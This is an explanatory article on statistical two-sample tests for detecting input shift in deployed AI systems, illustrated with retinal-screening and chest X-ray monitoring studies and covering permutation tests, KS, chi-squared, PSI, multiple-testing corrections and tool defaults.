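# Testing whether a deployed AI system's inputs have changed: kernel, classifier-based and embedding two-sample tests

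## What an input-shift test decides

An AI system's error rates in validation are a fair guide to its error rates in use only if the new inputs resemble the validation data. The system itself may give no sign that its inputs have changed. An image classifier, for example, returns a class and a confidence score for a blurred photograph as readily as for a sharp one. An input shift is a difference between the distribution of inputs in a system's validation data and the distribution it now receives. To look for one, statisticians use a two-sample test, which takes two sets of observations and decides whether both could plausibly come from the same distribution. In monitoring, one set is the reference sample, usually held-out validation data, which represents normal conditions. The other is the deployment window, a batch of recent inputs.

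Screening for diabetic retinopathy, a disease of the retina's blood vessels that can cause blindness, shows why one might test a system's inputs instead of only counting its errors. Aravind Eye Hospitals in southern India screens patients with a deep-learning system from Google and Verily that grades photographs of the back of the eye. The system had screened more than 600,000 people by the time Brant, Singh and colleagues (2025) reported on its accuracy in *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India*. Each quarter they drew about 400 images at random and had three ophthalmologists grade each one. Over four and a half years this produced 4,537 usable images from 45 sites, fewer than one for every hundred people screened. On these images the system had a sensitivity of 97.0% and a specificity of 96.4% for severe disease. But Brant and colleagues describe the process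 as costly, and they note that changes in how staff take the photographs, in camera calibration or in the mix of patients could degrade the system between rounds of grading.

Without paid graders, the labels have to come from ordinary care, which is slow. In *Performance and Effectiveness of Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Portugal*, the median wait between a positive screen and the ophthalmology appointment was 63 days, and waits within the most common referral category ranged from 8 to 354 days. Some labels never come. In the trial of *Autonomous artificial intelligence increases screening and follow-up for diabetic retinopathy in youth*, an autonomous AI flagged 25 young people, and 16 of them completed an eye-care visit within six months. Patients whom a system passes as healthy are even less well documented. The diabetes clinics among the Indian sites offered the photograph and the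 automated grade but no full eye examination, so a missed case there could go unrecorded for years.

*Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026) simulates how late labels delay the detection of a drop in performance. It feeds a classifier 300 cases a day while conditions drift in steps of about 1.7 days, and a monitor raises an alarm when precision, the share of positive predictions that are correct, has dropped by more than 5%. With instant labels, the alarm comes soon after the decline begins. With labels a week late, it lags by several steps. With delays of months to years, which are realistic for the mental-health outcomes at issue, the simulation ends before any alarm.

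Inputs can be checked as soon as they arrive, without waiting for labels. The review *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025) distinguishes supervised monitoring, which compares accuracy or a similar metric with its validation value, from unsupervised monitoring, which needs no labels and raises an alarm when a distribution (in the review, that of the model's outputs) has moved by more than some amount ε. Choosing ε is difficult because two batches of patients never match exactly, even when the population hasn't changed. A hypothesis test derives ε from a false-alarm rate fixed in advance.

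### The hypotheses and the two errors

Let P be the distribution behind the reference sample, x₁ to xₙ, and Q the distribution behind the deployment window, y₁ to yₘ. The null hypothesis, H₀, is that P = Q, and the alternative, H₁, is that P ≠ Q. Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018) set up shift detection for machine learning this way in *Failing Loudly*, with labelled data from P, unlabelled data from Q, and hypotheses about the inputs alone. P and Q are unknown, so the test has to rely on the two samples. H₁ covers any difference between P and Q, including darker photographs, older patients, or a single new camera with a slight colour cast.

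A test statistic is a number computed from the two samples that tends to be larger when the distributions differ. The absolute difference in average brightness between the reference photographs and the recent ones would serve. It will almost never be zero, even if nothing has changed, so the size of the number means nothing until one knows how large it gets by chance. That is what the p-value supplies: the probability, if P = Q, of a statistic at least as large as the one observed. The test rejects H₀, and the monitor raises an alarm, when the p-value is at or below the significance level alpha, often 0.05. (The p-value is not the probability that nothing has changed. Its calculation starts from the assumption that nothing has.)

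*Classical and quantum kernel fusion for two-sample testing* (2025) defines the two errors such a test can make. A false alarm, or type I error, is a rejection when P = Q, and alpha is the ceiling on its probability. A missed change, or type II error, is a failure to reject when P ≠ Q; if its probability is at most β, the test has power 1 − β. The analyst sets alpha directly, but power depends on the size and kind of the change, the number of observations and the test itself, so a power figure is meaningful only for a particular change and sample size. In *Distribution shift detection for the postmarket surveillance of medical AI algorithms*, Koch, Baumgartner and Berens (2024) estimate power by simulation. They create a known shift, repeatedly draw samples from both sides, and count the share of draws in which the test rejects. In their retinal photographs, the same method easily detected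 a change in image quality but detected a change in the patients' sex only after training on tens of thousands of images.

Liu and Gandy (2026), in *Kernel Tests of Equivalence*, point out that a failure to reject does not guarantee that P = Q, since the test may have lacked power. They also note that with enough data a test will eventually always reject, because no two real populations are exactly alike. A monitor with a small window may therefore miss harmful changes, and one with a huge window may raise alarms over trivial ones. A robust test is designed to avoid alarms over trivial changes by taking as its null hypothesis that a distance D between P and Q is at most some margin θ.

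Equivalence testing takes as its null hypothesis that D is at least θ, so a rejection is evidence that the two distributions are close, and the test controls the rate of wrongly declaring them close. Drug regulators use the same approach to compare generics with the original product. It is the better match for a hospital that wants to state that its inputs have *not* changed. However, Liu and Gandy found that the normal-approximation version of their test wrongly declares closeness too often when θ is small, while a resampling version controls this error but has less power. Someone also has to choose θ, in units of a statistical distance that clinicians have no feel for. The studies by Rabanser and colleagues and by Koch and colleagues both use the plain null, P = Q.

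### The permutation test

For most statistics worth using on images or text, no formula gives the distribution under H₀. A permutation test gets round this by producing the distribution from the data:

1. Compute the statistic on the two samples as they are.
2. Pool all n + m observations and forget which sample each came from.
3. Deal the pool at random into a group of n and a group of m, and compute the statistic again.
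4. Repeat step 3 B times, and let b be the number of reshuffles whose statistic matches or exceeds the observed one.
5. The p-value is (1 + b)/(1 + B). Reject H₀ if it is at or below alpha.

If P = Q, the labels "reference" and "recent" are arbitrary, so the real grouping is one of many equally likely arrangements, and its statistic should fall anywhere in the ranking with equal probability. A real shift tends to put the statistic near the top. This reasoning doesn't depend on the shape of the distributions or the choice of statistic, so the same five steps work for a difference in means and for far more elaborate comparisons.

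In an invented example, four reference photographs have brightness 52, 55, 58 and 61, and four recent ones have 47, 49, 50 and 54. The means are 56.5 and 50, a difference of 6.5. There are only 70 ways to split the eight photographs into two groups of four, so we can list them all instead of sampling. Of the B = 69 other splits, b = 3 give an absolute difference of 6.5 or more, so the p-value is 4/70, about 0.057. At alpha = 0.05 the test raises no alarm, which seems reasonable with only eight photographs, even though the recent ones look darker.

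The 1 in the formula counts the real arrangement, and people often leave it out. *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero* (Phipson and Smyth, 2010) shows that if b/B is used instead, the false-alarm rate under H₀ is (⌊Bα⌋ + 1)/(B + 1), where ⌊Bα⌋ is Bα rounded down. For alpha = 0.05, that is 5.9% with 100 reshuffles and 9.5% with 20. The harm is modest for a single test but grows with the number of tests. Phipson and Smyth give the example of 30,000 genes tested with 1,000 reshuffles each. Around 30 genes will have a p-value of exactly zero even if no gene differs between the groups, and they will stay significant after any correction for multiple testing. A monitor that checks thousands of input features one by one has the same problem.

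With 1 added to the numerator and denominator, the smallest possible p-value from B reshuffles is 1/(B + 1), so an alpha of 0.001 requires at least 999 reshuffles. Using too few reduces the test's power but does not make it invalid.

Hemerik and Goeman (2014), in *Exact testing with random permutations*, found a gap in Phipson and Smyth's argument and fixed it by requiring the reshuffles to come from a set that is a group in the algebraic sense. Such a set contains the original ordering, every reshuffle in it can be undone by another in the set, and doing any two in succession gives another in the set. Reshuffling the whole pool at random satisfies this condition. Allowing only "balanced" reshuffles, in which each new group takes equal numbers from the old ones, violates it and produces too many false alarms. When the condition holds, the false-alarm rate is at most alpha for any sample size,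 and slightly below alpha if many reshuffles tie.

The test also assumes that the observations are independent, or at least interchangeable under H₀, and this is probably the easiest assumption to break in practice. The Indian clinics took up to three photographs of each eye, and photographs of one eye resemble each other. If all of them go into the pool as separate items, the reshuffles scatter them across both groups, which makes the chance differences too small, so the monitor raises too many false alarms. Using one image per patient avoids the problem.

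### Subgroup shift and inputs never seen before

Many monitoring systems already screen each input for oddity and flag the outliers. It is natural to ask why that would not be enough.

Checking each new input individually works when the inputs are of a kind that the validation data did not contain, such as photographs too poor to interpret. It fails for a subgroup shift, a change in the mix of cases in which no single new case looks unusual. Suppose a hospital validates a model on adults of all ages and then uses it mostly on the elderly. Every elderly patient resembles some patient in the validation data. The distribution of new inputs, Q, has probability only where the validation distribution, P, also does, yet P ≠ Q.

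*Hidden in Plain Sight* (Koch, Schürch and colleagues, 2022) shows the difference with handwritten digits. It tested ODIN, an established outlier detector that uses a classifier's confidence, with the threshold set to accept 95% of normal images. When the normal data had no fives and the new data were all fives, ODIN flagged 80% of the new images. When the normal data included fives, so that the new images were a subgroup, ODIN flagged 4%, which is no more than the 5% of normal images it rejects anyway. A better outlier detector would not have helped in the second setup, because each five was a normal image and the shift was in the batch as a whole, which contained only fives.

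Subgroup shifts matter because a model's accuracy often differs between subgroups. The retinal model of Koch and colleagues detected between 50% and 79% of the cases that needed referral, depending on the patients' ethnicity, so a change in the ethnic mix would change its overall performance. A hospital that records the relevant attribute can track it directly, but often nobody has measured or thought of that attribute, and the hospital can only test the images.

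A two-sample test compares whole batches, so, as Rabanser and colleagues note, it cannot tell whether any given input is an outlier. One corrupt photograph among a thousand will hardly change a statistic computed over all of them. A clinic that wants to detect both shifts across a batch and single outliers needs an outlier detector as well as a two-sample test.

### From an alarm to the choices behind it

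A rejection does not show that the model's accuracy fell. Rabanser and colleagues observe that distributions shift constantly in practice, often benignly. For this reason, Koch and colleagues treat an alarm as the start of an investigation that may end with no corrective action.

Accuracy can also fall without an alarm. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) distinguishes covariate shift, where the inputs change but their relation to the labels does not, from concept drift, where that relation changes but the inputs do not. Even a very powerful test cannot detect pure concept drift from inputs alone. In the simulation in *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation*, precision fell from 0.78 to below 0.70, and none of the label-free monitors gave a reliable signal.

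What a test can find depends on four choices, made in order: the reference, the representation, the statistic and the threshold. The reference determines what counts as a change. For example, a camera that a clinic replaced two years ago still counts as a shift if the reference is the original validation images, but not if it is last quarter's images. The representation is the set of numbers the test runs on, such as raw pixels, a shorter summary of them, or the deployed model's outputs. Any summary maps many different inputs to the same numbers, so, as Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge, one can always construct a shift that disappears in the summary, though they think such cases are very unlikely without an adversary. Raw pixels lose no information, but their irrelevant variation makes a small change hard to detect.

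The statistic then determines which differences in those numbers count most. Average brightness, for example, will miss a change that makes half the photographs darker and the other half lighter by the same amount. The threshold turns the statistic into a decision, and the permutation test sets that threshold correctly for one comparison. A monitor that runs every week at alpha = 0.05 will raise between two and three false alarms a year on average even if the inputs never change, so the threshold has to account for how often the test runs.

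## Choosing the reference sample, the window and the sample size

The reference sample has to contain the normal variation of a clinic's ordinary operation. Statistical process control, a set of methods for monitoring production lines, separates common-cause variation, the fluctuation that a stable process always shows, from special-cause variation, which has a specific source such as a broken part. *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement* applies this distinction to hospital AI, where an alarm should indicate a special cause. A reference sample of one skilled operator's photographs from one quiet week has too little common-cause variation, so other operators' work will look like a shift.

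Even a varied reference can be the wrong one for the question. Comparing current inputs with validation data tests whether they still resemble the data used to measure the system's accuracy. Comparing them with images from a site's first months of use tests whether inputs there have changed since. *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data* defines drift in the second way, as a difference between samples from the same context at different times. It treats differences between locations as a matter of generalisability, to be examined before deployment. If the validation images came from other hospitals, the first window at a new site may well trigger an alarm even though nothing there has changed.

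Another option is a rolling reference, such as the previous quarter's images. This reference changes along with the inputs, so it hides gradual change. If a camera's lamp loses 1% of its brightness each month, the images are only about 3% darker than those from three months earlier, but after two years they are 21% darker than the validation images. Testing against a fixed reference as well would catch this.

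### Why training data makes a poor reference

A model picks up details of its training examples, so its outputs on them differ from its outputs on new examples of the same kind. A retinal classifier might have an average confidence of 0.99 on its training photographs and 0.93 on new photographs from the same camera. A test on those confidences, with the training set as reference, would reject the null hypothesis even though the inputs have not changed. The same problem arises with any representation fitted to the reference sample. Rabanser and colleagues avoided it by fitting their data reductions on training images and then testing validation images against test images, neither of which they had used for fitting.

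Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026), in *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*, monitored chest X-ray classifiers through 64 principal components, the directions along which the images' features vary most. They estimated the components from 2,000 reference images and drew the 200 reference images for each test from the same 2,000, which they acknowledge leaves some dependence between fitting and testing. Their checks on unchanged images showed no obvious excess of false alarms, though 30 checks per setting may be too few to detect a moderate one.

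Training data can also differ from later data for reasons unrelated to fitting. Rabanser and colleagues detected a shift between the official training and test sets of MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, even though the two sets look like a random split. Many of the most atypical images showed the digit 6. Sixes in the training set lean slightly to the right, while those in the test set are more open and centred. A Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) test, which compares the distribution of a single number in two samples, gave a p-value of 2.7 × 10⁻¹⁰ on the sixes, far below the threshold of 6.3 × 10⁻⁵ (roughly 0.05 divided by the 784 pixels). The shift appeared harmless when they checked the classifier's accuracy on the images most typical of the new data. Monitoring a digit reader with the training set as reference could therefore trigger an alarm on the first day, because of a difference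 that dates from the making of the dataset.

### Patients, clinics and time

The permutation test is valid if the pooled observations are exchangeable when nothing has changed, meaning every reordering of them is equally probable. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable, but samples with several photographs per patient, like those from the Indian clinics, are not.

The dataset of Koch and colleagues has 130,486 images from 31,805 patients, about four each. Suppose the test statistic is a difference in means and any two images of the same patient have a correlation of 0.5. The true variance of the statistic is then 1 + 3 × 0.5 = 2.5 times the variance estimated by reshuffling individual images, and a test with a nominal false-alarm rate of 5% has an actual rate of about 21%. *Permutation tests under a rotating sampling plan with clustered data* (2020) reports simulations in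 which standard tests for a difference in means that ignored the clusters had false-alarm rates of 9% to 14%, and a permutation procedure suited to the clusters brought the rates close to 5%.

One can also keep every image and permute patients instead of images, so that all of a patient's images move between the groups together. The number of patients still limits the test's power. Both this method and keeping one image per patient require patient identifiers. The packaged X-ray data that Badea and colleagues used had none, so they had to rely on the collection's published split to keep reference patients out of the monitored sample, and could not check that it did.

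Clinics form clusters too, and moving whole clinics between groups leaves very few possible reshuffles. If the same clinics appear in both samples, it is better to reshuffle images within each clinic. *Finite-sample Valid Permutation Inference under Multi-way Clustering* (2026) describes such a procedure for data in cells, which here might be combinations of clinic and camera. Permuting separately within each cell keeps the test valid at any sample size, provided observations are exchangeable within each cell, even if the cells differ arbitrarily. A cell contributes only if it holds both reference and recent images, so a camera that appears only in the new window drops out of the test.

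Correlation over time can do far more damage. Chwialkowski, Sejdinovic and Gretton (2014), in *A Wild Bootstrap for Degenerate Kernel Tests*, ran a permutation test based on maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), a distance between distributions computed from average similarities within and between samples. The samples had identical distributions, so every rejection was a false alarm. At a significance level of 0.05, the test rejected 4% of the time when the draws were independent and 68% of the time when both samples came from a Gibbs sampler, which generates each draw from the previous one. With synthetic sounds that varied slowly from one period to the next, it rejected in more than 96% of runs.

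Their alternative, the wild bootstrap, keeps the observations in order and multiplies each one's contribution to the statistic by a random number. Neighbouring random numbers are similar, so the simulated statistics retain the dependence between neighbouring observations. This greatly reduced the false-alarm rate, to 6–11% for the Gibbs draws, depending on the version, and 11–15% for the sounds. Those rates are still above the nominal 5%. The method requires a stationary process, one whose distribution stays the same over time. It also assumes, as *Kernel Two-Sample and Independence Tests for Non-Stationary Random Processes* (2020) points out, that measurements far enough apart in time are independent. Seasonal changes make a process non-stationary. The simplest remedy is to compare the same season across years, such as this January with previous Januaries, which requires a reference that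 covers at least a year.

### Context-aware comparison

Matching on the calendar works when the expected change is simple. Often, though, the window mixes conditions in proportions that no single slice of the reference reproduces, and the mix itself then triggers alarms. *From Tea Leaves to System Maps* (Leest, Raibulet and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 94 studies on monitoring, reports that two-sample tests alert too often when nobody has encoded what is normal. Teams commonly respond by making the monitor less sensitive, which also makes it miss changes they care about.

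*Context-Aware Drift Detection* (Cobb and Van Looveren, 2022) instead lets the user name a context, such as time of day or weather, whose distribution may change freely. The null hypothesis is that inputs with the same context have the same distribution in the reference and in the window. In the paper's example, a batch of images taken at night may consist entirely of wolves and owls without causing an alarm, but owls in a daytime batch count as a change.

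The statistic is a weighted form of MMD. The method sets aside some of the window's contexts, for example a quarter of them. For each one it computes a discrepancy in which only images with similar contexts carry much weight, and then it averages the results. Plain reshuffling would give the wrong p-value, because it would spread night images over both groups when the real window contains little else. So the method first trains a classifier to estimate, from the context alone, the probability that an observation belongs to the window. It then redraws each observation's label at random with that probability and recomputes the statistic, many times over. (The published formula for the p-value leaves out the added 1 that Phipson and Smyth call for, so it can return zero.)

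In simulations, even a slight narrowing of the context made ordinary two-sample tests raise far too many false alarms, while the context-aware test kept its false-alarm rate at the nominal level. Cobb and Van Looveren also tried subsampling the reference until its contexts matched the window's. This worked well when the context was a single number, but it failed when the context was a model's predictions over six groups of photographs, because matching requires estimating the density of contexts, which is hard in six dimensions. The context-aware test was also more powerful than an ordinary MMD test when only one or two of the six groups had really changed, and about equally powerful when three or more had.

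The method requires every context in the window to occur in the reference as well, so it can't help with a new clinic or a season unlike any in the reference. By design, it also ignores any change that the context explains, including harmful ones. For example, conditioning on patients' ethnicity would suppress alarms about a change in ethnic mix, even though the retinal model of Koch and colleagues misses more disease in some groups than in others. A context is therefore a poor choice if the model's accuracy varies with it, unless someone tracks that context separately.

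### The smallest change worth detecting

A large sample can make even a trivial difference statistically significant. Suppose the brightness of photographs has standard deviation σ, its mean has moved by δ, and each sample has n images. The test statistic for a difference in means then averages (δ/σ)√(n/2), and the test rejects at the 0.05 level if the statistic exceeds 1.96. If δ is 2% of σ, an imperceptible change, the average is 0.45 with 1,000 images per sample, and the test will rarely reject. With 100,000 images per sample and the same change, the average is 4.5 and the p-value is typically below 0.0001.

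Choosing a sample size requires first deciding the smallest change worth detecting. The same formula then gives the size. For 80% power, each sample needs about 15.7 × (σ/δ)² images, which is 63 for a shift of half a standard deviation, 1,570 for a tenth and 39,000 for a fiftieth.

The smallest change worth detecting should be based on the model's behaviour where possible. The retinal model of Koch and colleagues detected 66% of referable cases among Latin American patients and 54% among white patients. If a clinic will tolerate a loss of three percentage points in overall sensitivity, the smallest change worth detecting is a shift of 25 percentage points from Latin American to white patients among those with referable disease. Engineers often set this figure by judgement instead. Leest and colleagues mention rules such as an alert when the share of premium accounts changes by more than ten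 percent, which may be recorded only in chat messages and personal notes.

If a window is much larger than the plan requires, one can subsample it to the planned size. This makes alarms about trivial changes less frequent but does not eliminate them, because a test with 80% power to detect the chosen change still has about 29% power to detect a change half as large. Effect-size measures such as the population stability index, or a kernel equivalence test, address the size of the change more directly.

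### How long a window, and how large a reference

A longer window collects more images but dilutes a recent change. If a clinic replaces its camera three days before the end of a 30-day window, only a tenth of the images come from the new one. Rabanser and colleagues measured this effect in simulated shifts. With 100 recent images, their best method detected 64% of shifts that altered every image, 53% of those that altered half and 25% of those that altered a tenth. With 1,000 images, it detected 54% of the shifts that altered a tenth. A short window may work better if the team expects sudden changes, and a long one if it expects slow changes. Either should cover whole weeks if the mix of patients varies by weekday.

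Enlarging the reference is easier than enlarging the window, because the reference images already exist, but the benefit is limited. The variance of a difference in means is proportional to 1/n + 1/m, where n is the reference size and m is the window size. With a window of 200 images, increasing the reference from 200 to 2,000 images cuts the variance by 45%, and the total reduction stays below 50% however large the reference gets.

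### Setting the sample size by simulation

The formula for n applies to a difference in one mean. For tests on images or text the analyst can find the sample size by simulation:

1. Set aside a large pool of clean data that nobody has used for fitting, with patient identifiers.
2. Draw many pairs of samples from the pool, with no patient in both, and run the complete test on each pair. The share of rejections is the false-alarm rate, which should be close to alpha.
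3. Inject the smallest change worth detecting into one sample of each pair, for example by darkening some of the images or over-representing a subgroup.
4. Count the rejections at each of several sample sizes, and take the smallest size that reaches the desired power.

Step 2 needs many pairs to measure the false alarm rate precisely. Badea and colleagues used 30 per setting and saw one or two false alarms in each. Two false alarms in 30 pairs give an exact 95% confidence interval of 0.8% to 22% for the rate, so such a check cannot distinguish a sound test from one that raises four times too many false alarms. With 1,000 independent pairs, the margin around 5% is about 1.4 points either way.

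Drawing both samples at random from a single pool also hides any difference between the reference and normal later data, such as the one found in MNIST. Badea and colleagues therefore repeated the check with reference images from the validation set and clean images from the test set, and again saw one or two alarms in 30. A hospital can run the same check on data from two past periods with no known change.

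Steps 3 and 4 produce a power curve. In one of the simulations of Koch and colleagues, the reference contained retinal photographs of all acceptable qualities and the window only those of the lowest acceptable quality. They used a domain classifier, a model trained to distinguish reference images from recent ones, with a training set of 1,000 images, and obtained these detection rates:

| Test images | 10 | 30 | 50 | 100 | 200 | 500 |
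|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection rate | 14% | 29% | 47% | 81% | 96% | 100% |

A clinic that wants 80% power against this change needs about 100 test images, plus the recent images used to train the classifier. For photographs too poor to interpret, 100 training images and 50 test images from each side were enough for perfect detection. The curve holds only for the injected change, and real changes may be subtler or mixed. Koch and colleagues therefore recommend also testing a monitor, before it goes live, on historical records of shifts that a deployed system has encountered.

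## Testing one feature at a time

The simplest way to test inputs with many features is to compare each feature separately. A hospital whose model reads patient records can check age, then blood glucose, then the clinic that made the referral. If the model reads photographs, the hospital can check brightness, contrast and other summaries. An alarm from one of these checks also shows which feature changed.

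Some methods are hypothesis tests with a stated false-alarm rate. Others measure the distance between two distributions and raise an alarm when it exceeds a customary cut-off.

### Tests with a stated false-alarm rate

The KS test, which Rabanser and colleagues used on the MNIST sixes, is for numerical features. Let F(z) be the share of a sample's values that are at or below z. The KS statistic D is the largest gap between the two samples' shares at any z:

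D = max over z of |F_reference(z) − F_window(z)|

In the earlier example, the reference photographs had brightness 52, 55, 58 and 61, and the recent ones 47, 49, 50 and 54. At z = 50, three quarters of the recent values are at or below z and none of the reference values are, so the gap is 0.75, the largest at any z. Of the 70 ways to split the eight photographs, 16 give a D of at least 0.75, so the p-value is 0.23. The test based on the difference in means gave a p-value of 0.057. KS uses only the order of the values, which makes it weaker against a plain shift in the mean, but it can also detect changes in spread or shape that don't change the mean.

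For larger samples, the test rejects when D exceeds c√((n + m)/(nm)), where c = √(−½ ln(α/2)), or 1.36 at α = 0.05. With 500 cases in each sample, the threshold is 0.086. If the feature is normally distributed, a D of that size corresponds to a shift in the mean of about 0.22 standard deviations. The formula assumes a continuous feature. With heavily rounded values, such as age in whole years, the test raises false alarms at a rate below α and loses some power.

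D measures only the largest gap, so a second change elsewhere in the distribution can leave it unchanged. NannyML's *Choosing Univariate Drift Detection Methods*, a guide to an open-source monitoring library, gives the example of a feature whose distribution has two peaks, where moving both peaks gave the same D as moving one.

The chi-squared test is the usual choice for categorical features. It puts the counts in a table with one row per sample and one column per category, then calculates the count expected in each cell if both samples had the same proportions. The statistic is the sum over all cells of (observed − expected)²/expected. If the feature has C categories and its distribution has not changed, the statistic approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with C − 1 degrees of freedom.

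Suppose 500 reference photographs include 250 from camera A, 200 from B and 50 from C, and 500 recent ones include 225, 200 and 75. The expected counts in each sample are 237.5, 200 and 62.5. The chi-squared statistic is 6.3 (p = 0.04), which exceeds the 5% threshold of 5.99 for two degrees of freedom. The chi-squared approximation is poor when expected counts are very small, and NannyML's *Presenting Univariate Drift Detection Methods* warns of false alarms for features with many rare categories. A permutation test avoids the approximation.

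### Distances with a customary cut-off

Banks commonly monitor credit-scoring models, which estimate the risk that borrowers will default, with the population stability index (PSI). The analyst sorts cases into B bins. If pⱼ is bin j's share of the reference and qⱼ its share of the window, then

PSI = Σ (qⱼ − pⱼ) ln(qⱼ/pⱼ)

For the three cameras the PSI is 0.026. Potgieter, Van Zyl and colleagues (2023), in *The Population Resemblance Statistic*, trace the index's name and usual cut-offs to a 1994 work on credit scoring by Lewis. In his scheme, a PSI below 0.10 requires no action, one between 0.10 and 0.25 calls for further investigation, and one above 0.25 may require the bank to rebuild the model. Lewis did not derive these cut-offs from a hypothesis test, and they don't account for sample size.

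The PSI expected by chance depends heavily on sample size, though. If nothing has changed, PSI × nm/(n + m) approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with B − 1 degrees of freedom. For the cameras this product is 6.4, close to the chi-squared statistic of 6.3. With ten bins and 50 cases in each sample, an unchanged feature has an average PSI of about 0.36, already above the cut-off for rebuilding the model. With 500 cases in each sample the average is 0.036, and a test at the 5% level would reject when PSI exceeds 0.068.

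Potgieter and colleagues ran a million simulations per setting, treating the reference proportions as known exactly. With ten categories and no change in the population, the PSI reached 0.25 in 24% of runs with 50 recent cases and in none with 500. When they shifted the population to a true PSI of 0.1, the index reached 0.25 in 55% of runs with 50 cases and 0.03% with 500. They count the 0.03% as a failure to detect a moderate shift. But under Lewis's scheme a true PSI of 0.1 doesn't call for a rebuild, so a PSI below 0.25 is the correct result, and the false alarms in small samples are the clearer defect.

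Their proposed replacement is a chi-squared statistic whose null hypothesis is instead that no category's share has moved by more than a margin δ, such as five percentage points. This is a robust test of the kind Liu and Gandy describe, with the margin in units a manager can understand. Its threshold depends on the sample size and the number of categories. The margin cannot exceed the smallest reference share, so a category with 2% of cases limits δ to two percentage points.

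The Jensen–Shannon distance compares each distribution with their average, M = ½(P + Q). The Kullback–Leibler divergence from P to M is KL(P‖M) = Σ pⱼ ln(pⱼ/mⱼ), which is zero when the two distributions are the same. The Jensen–Shannon divergence is the mean of KL(P‖M) and KL(Q‖M), and the distance is its square root. For the cameras, the distance is 0.056. It remains finite when a category is missing from one sample, whereas the PSI formula then involves dividing by zero or taking the logarithm of zero. When P and Q are close, the Jensen–Shannon divergence is about an eighth of the PSI. Monitoring tools use both the distance and the divergence, and a cut-off of 0.1 on the distance is equivalent to 0.01 on the divergence.

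Unlike PSI and Jensen–Shannon, the Wasserstein distance takes account of how far values have moved once they have left their old bins. It is the area between the two cumulative curves or, equivalently for samples of equal size, the average gap between the sorted values. For the eight photographs it is (5 + 6 + 8 + 7)/4 = 6.5 units of brightness. The distance is sensitive to outliers. If two samples of 500 ages are identical except that someone has typed one 45 as 450, the Wasserstein distance is 0.81 years and the KS statistic only 0.002. Since the distance is in the feature's units, tools often divide it by the feature's standard deviation.

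Converting each cut-off to a mean shift in a normally distributed feature makes them comparable. If the mean moves by d standard deviations, the PSI before binning is d², so PSI cut-offs of 0.10 and 0.25 correspond to shifts of 0.32 and 0.50 standard deviations. A Jensen–Shannon distance of 0.1 corresponds to a shift of about 0.28 standard deviations, and a normalised Wasserstein distance of 0.1 to exactly 0.1.

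Distances can depend on sample size, although they are sometimes recommended over p-values on the grounds that they don't. In one of NannyML's simulations, a category's share went from 50% to 80%. As the window grew from 100 to 1,000 cases, the Jensen–Shannon distance stayed about the same while the chi-squared statistic rose. But when both samples came from the same distribution, the distance fell as the window grew, because it came entirely from sampling noise. It also rose with the number of categories. A fixed cut-off on a distance therefore also has a false-alarm rate, which nobody has calculated.

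### Thirty features, thirty chances of a false alarm

Suppose a hospital monitors 30 numerical features with 500 cases in each sample and runs a KS test on each feature at the 0.05 level. If nothing has changed and the features are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95³⁰, or 79%. On average, 1.5 of the 30 tests will reject.

The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests, so with 30 features each is tested at 0.05/30 = 0.00167. This keeps the chance of any false alarm to at most 5% however the features depend on one another, which is why Rabanser and colleagues chose it. The correction also reduces power. The KS threshold rises from 0.086 to 0.119, and the corresponding shift in a normal mean rises from 0.22 to 0.30 standard deviations. With 100,000 cases a side, the uncorrected threshold is about 0.006, which corresponds to a shift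 of 0.015 standard deviations. The correction raises that threshold only to 0.008, so it does little to prevent alarms over trivial differences.

Holm's method is a less strict version of Bonferroni. It sorts the p-values and compares the smallest with α/K, the next with α/(K − 1), and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold. Like Bonferroni, it controls the chance of even one false alarm, however the tests depend on each other. Its first step is the same as Bonferroni's, so the two methods always agree on whether any feature has changed, but Holm may flag additional features.

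Benjamini and Hochberg's method controls the false discovery rate, the expected share of alarms that are false. It finds the largest k for which the k-th smallest p-value is at most kα/K, and raises an alarm for the k features with the smallest p-values. Suppose α is 0.05, the five smallest of 30 p-values are 0.0012, 0.0017, 0.0030, 0.0065 and 0.02, and the rest are above 0.05. Bonferroni raises an alarm for one feature, Holm for two, and Benjamini–Hochberg for four. If no feature has changed, every alarm is false, so the chance of any alarm equals the false discovery rate and is also at most α. The guarantee holds for independent features and for certain kinds of positive dependence. Dividing α by 1 + ½ + ⅓ + … + 1/K, which is about 4 for 30 features, extends it to every kind of dependence.

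If the only question is whether anything changed, one can combine the features' p-values into a single p-value. The Cauchy combination converts each p-value to tan((0.5 − p)π), averages the results to get T, and returns 0.5 − arctan(T)/π. The harmonic mean method returns K/Σ(1/pᵢ), where K is the number of features. Small p-values dominate both results. Both methods control the chance of a false alarm, but neither identifies which features changed. If 30 closely related features all have p = 0.01, Bonferroni's combined p-value is 0.30, while both of the other methods give 0.01.

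These methods are only approximately valid under dependence. The Cauchy method is most accurate at small significance levels, under conditions on how the test statistics depend on each other. A p-value of exactly 1, which KS can return for small samples, makes the Cauchy sum minus infinity, so one has to cap such values just below 1. The plain harmonic mean is also slightly too small to be a valid p-value. Multiplying it by e ln K, about 9.2 for 30 features, makes it valid under any dependence and raises the 0.01 to 0.09.

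A permutation test can account for this dependence. It reshuffles whole patient records between the two groups many times, recomputes all 30 KS statistics each time, and keeps the largest. The alarm threshold is the 95th percentile of those maxima. When features are nearly copies of one another, this threshold is close to the uncorrected 0.086, whereas the Bonferroni threshold is still 0.119. The permutation test takes more computation, and as before, the records must be exchangeable when nothing has changed.

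### What monitoring tools do by default

Evidently, an open-source library, chooses its method based on the column type and the size of the reference data, according to Evidently AI's *Customize Data Drift*. With up to 1,000 reference rows, it uses KS tests for numerical columns, chi-squared tests for categorical columns and a test of proportions for binary columns, all at the 0.05 level. With more rows, it uses the normalised Wasserstein distance and the Jensen–Shannon distance, with a cut-off of 0.1, because, as Evidently AI explains, even tiny differences look significant in large datasets.

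The switch depends only on the size of the reference, which can cause false alarms when the window is small. With 1,001 reference rows and 200 recent ones, an unchanged normal feature has an average normalised Wasserstein distance of about 0.10, and many unchanged windows will therefore raise an alarm. An unchanged feature with 20 equally common categories has an average Jensen–Shannon distance of about 0.12.

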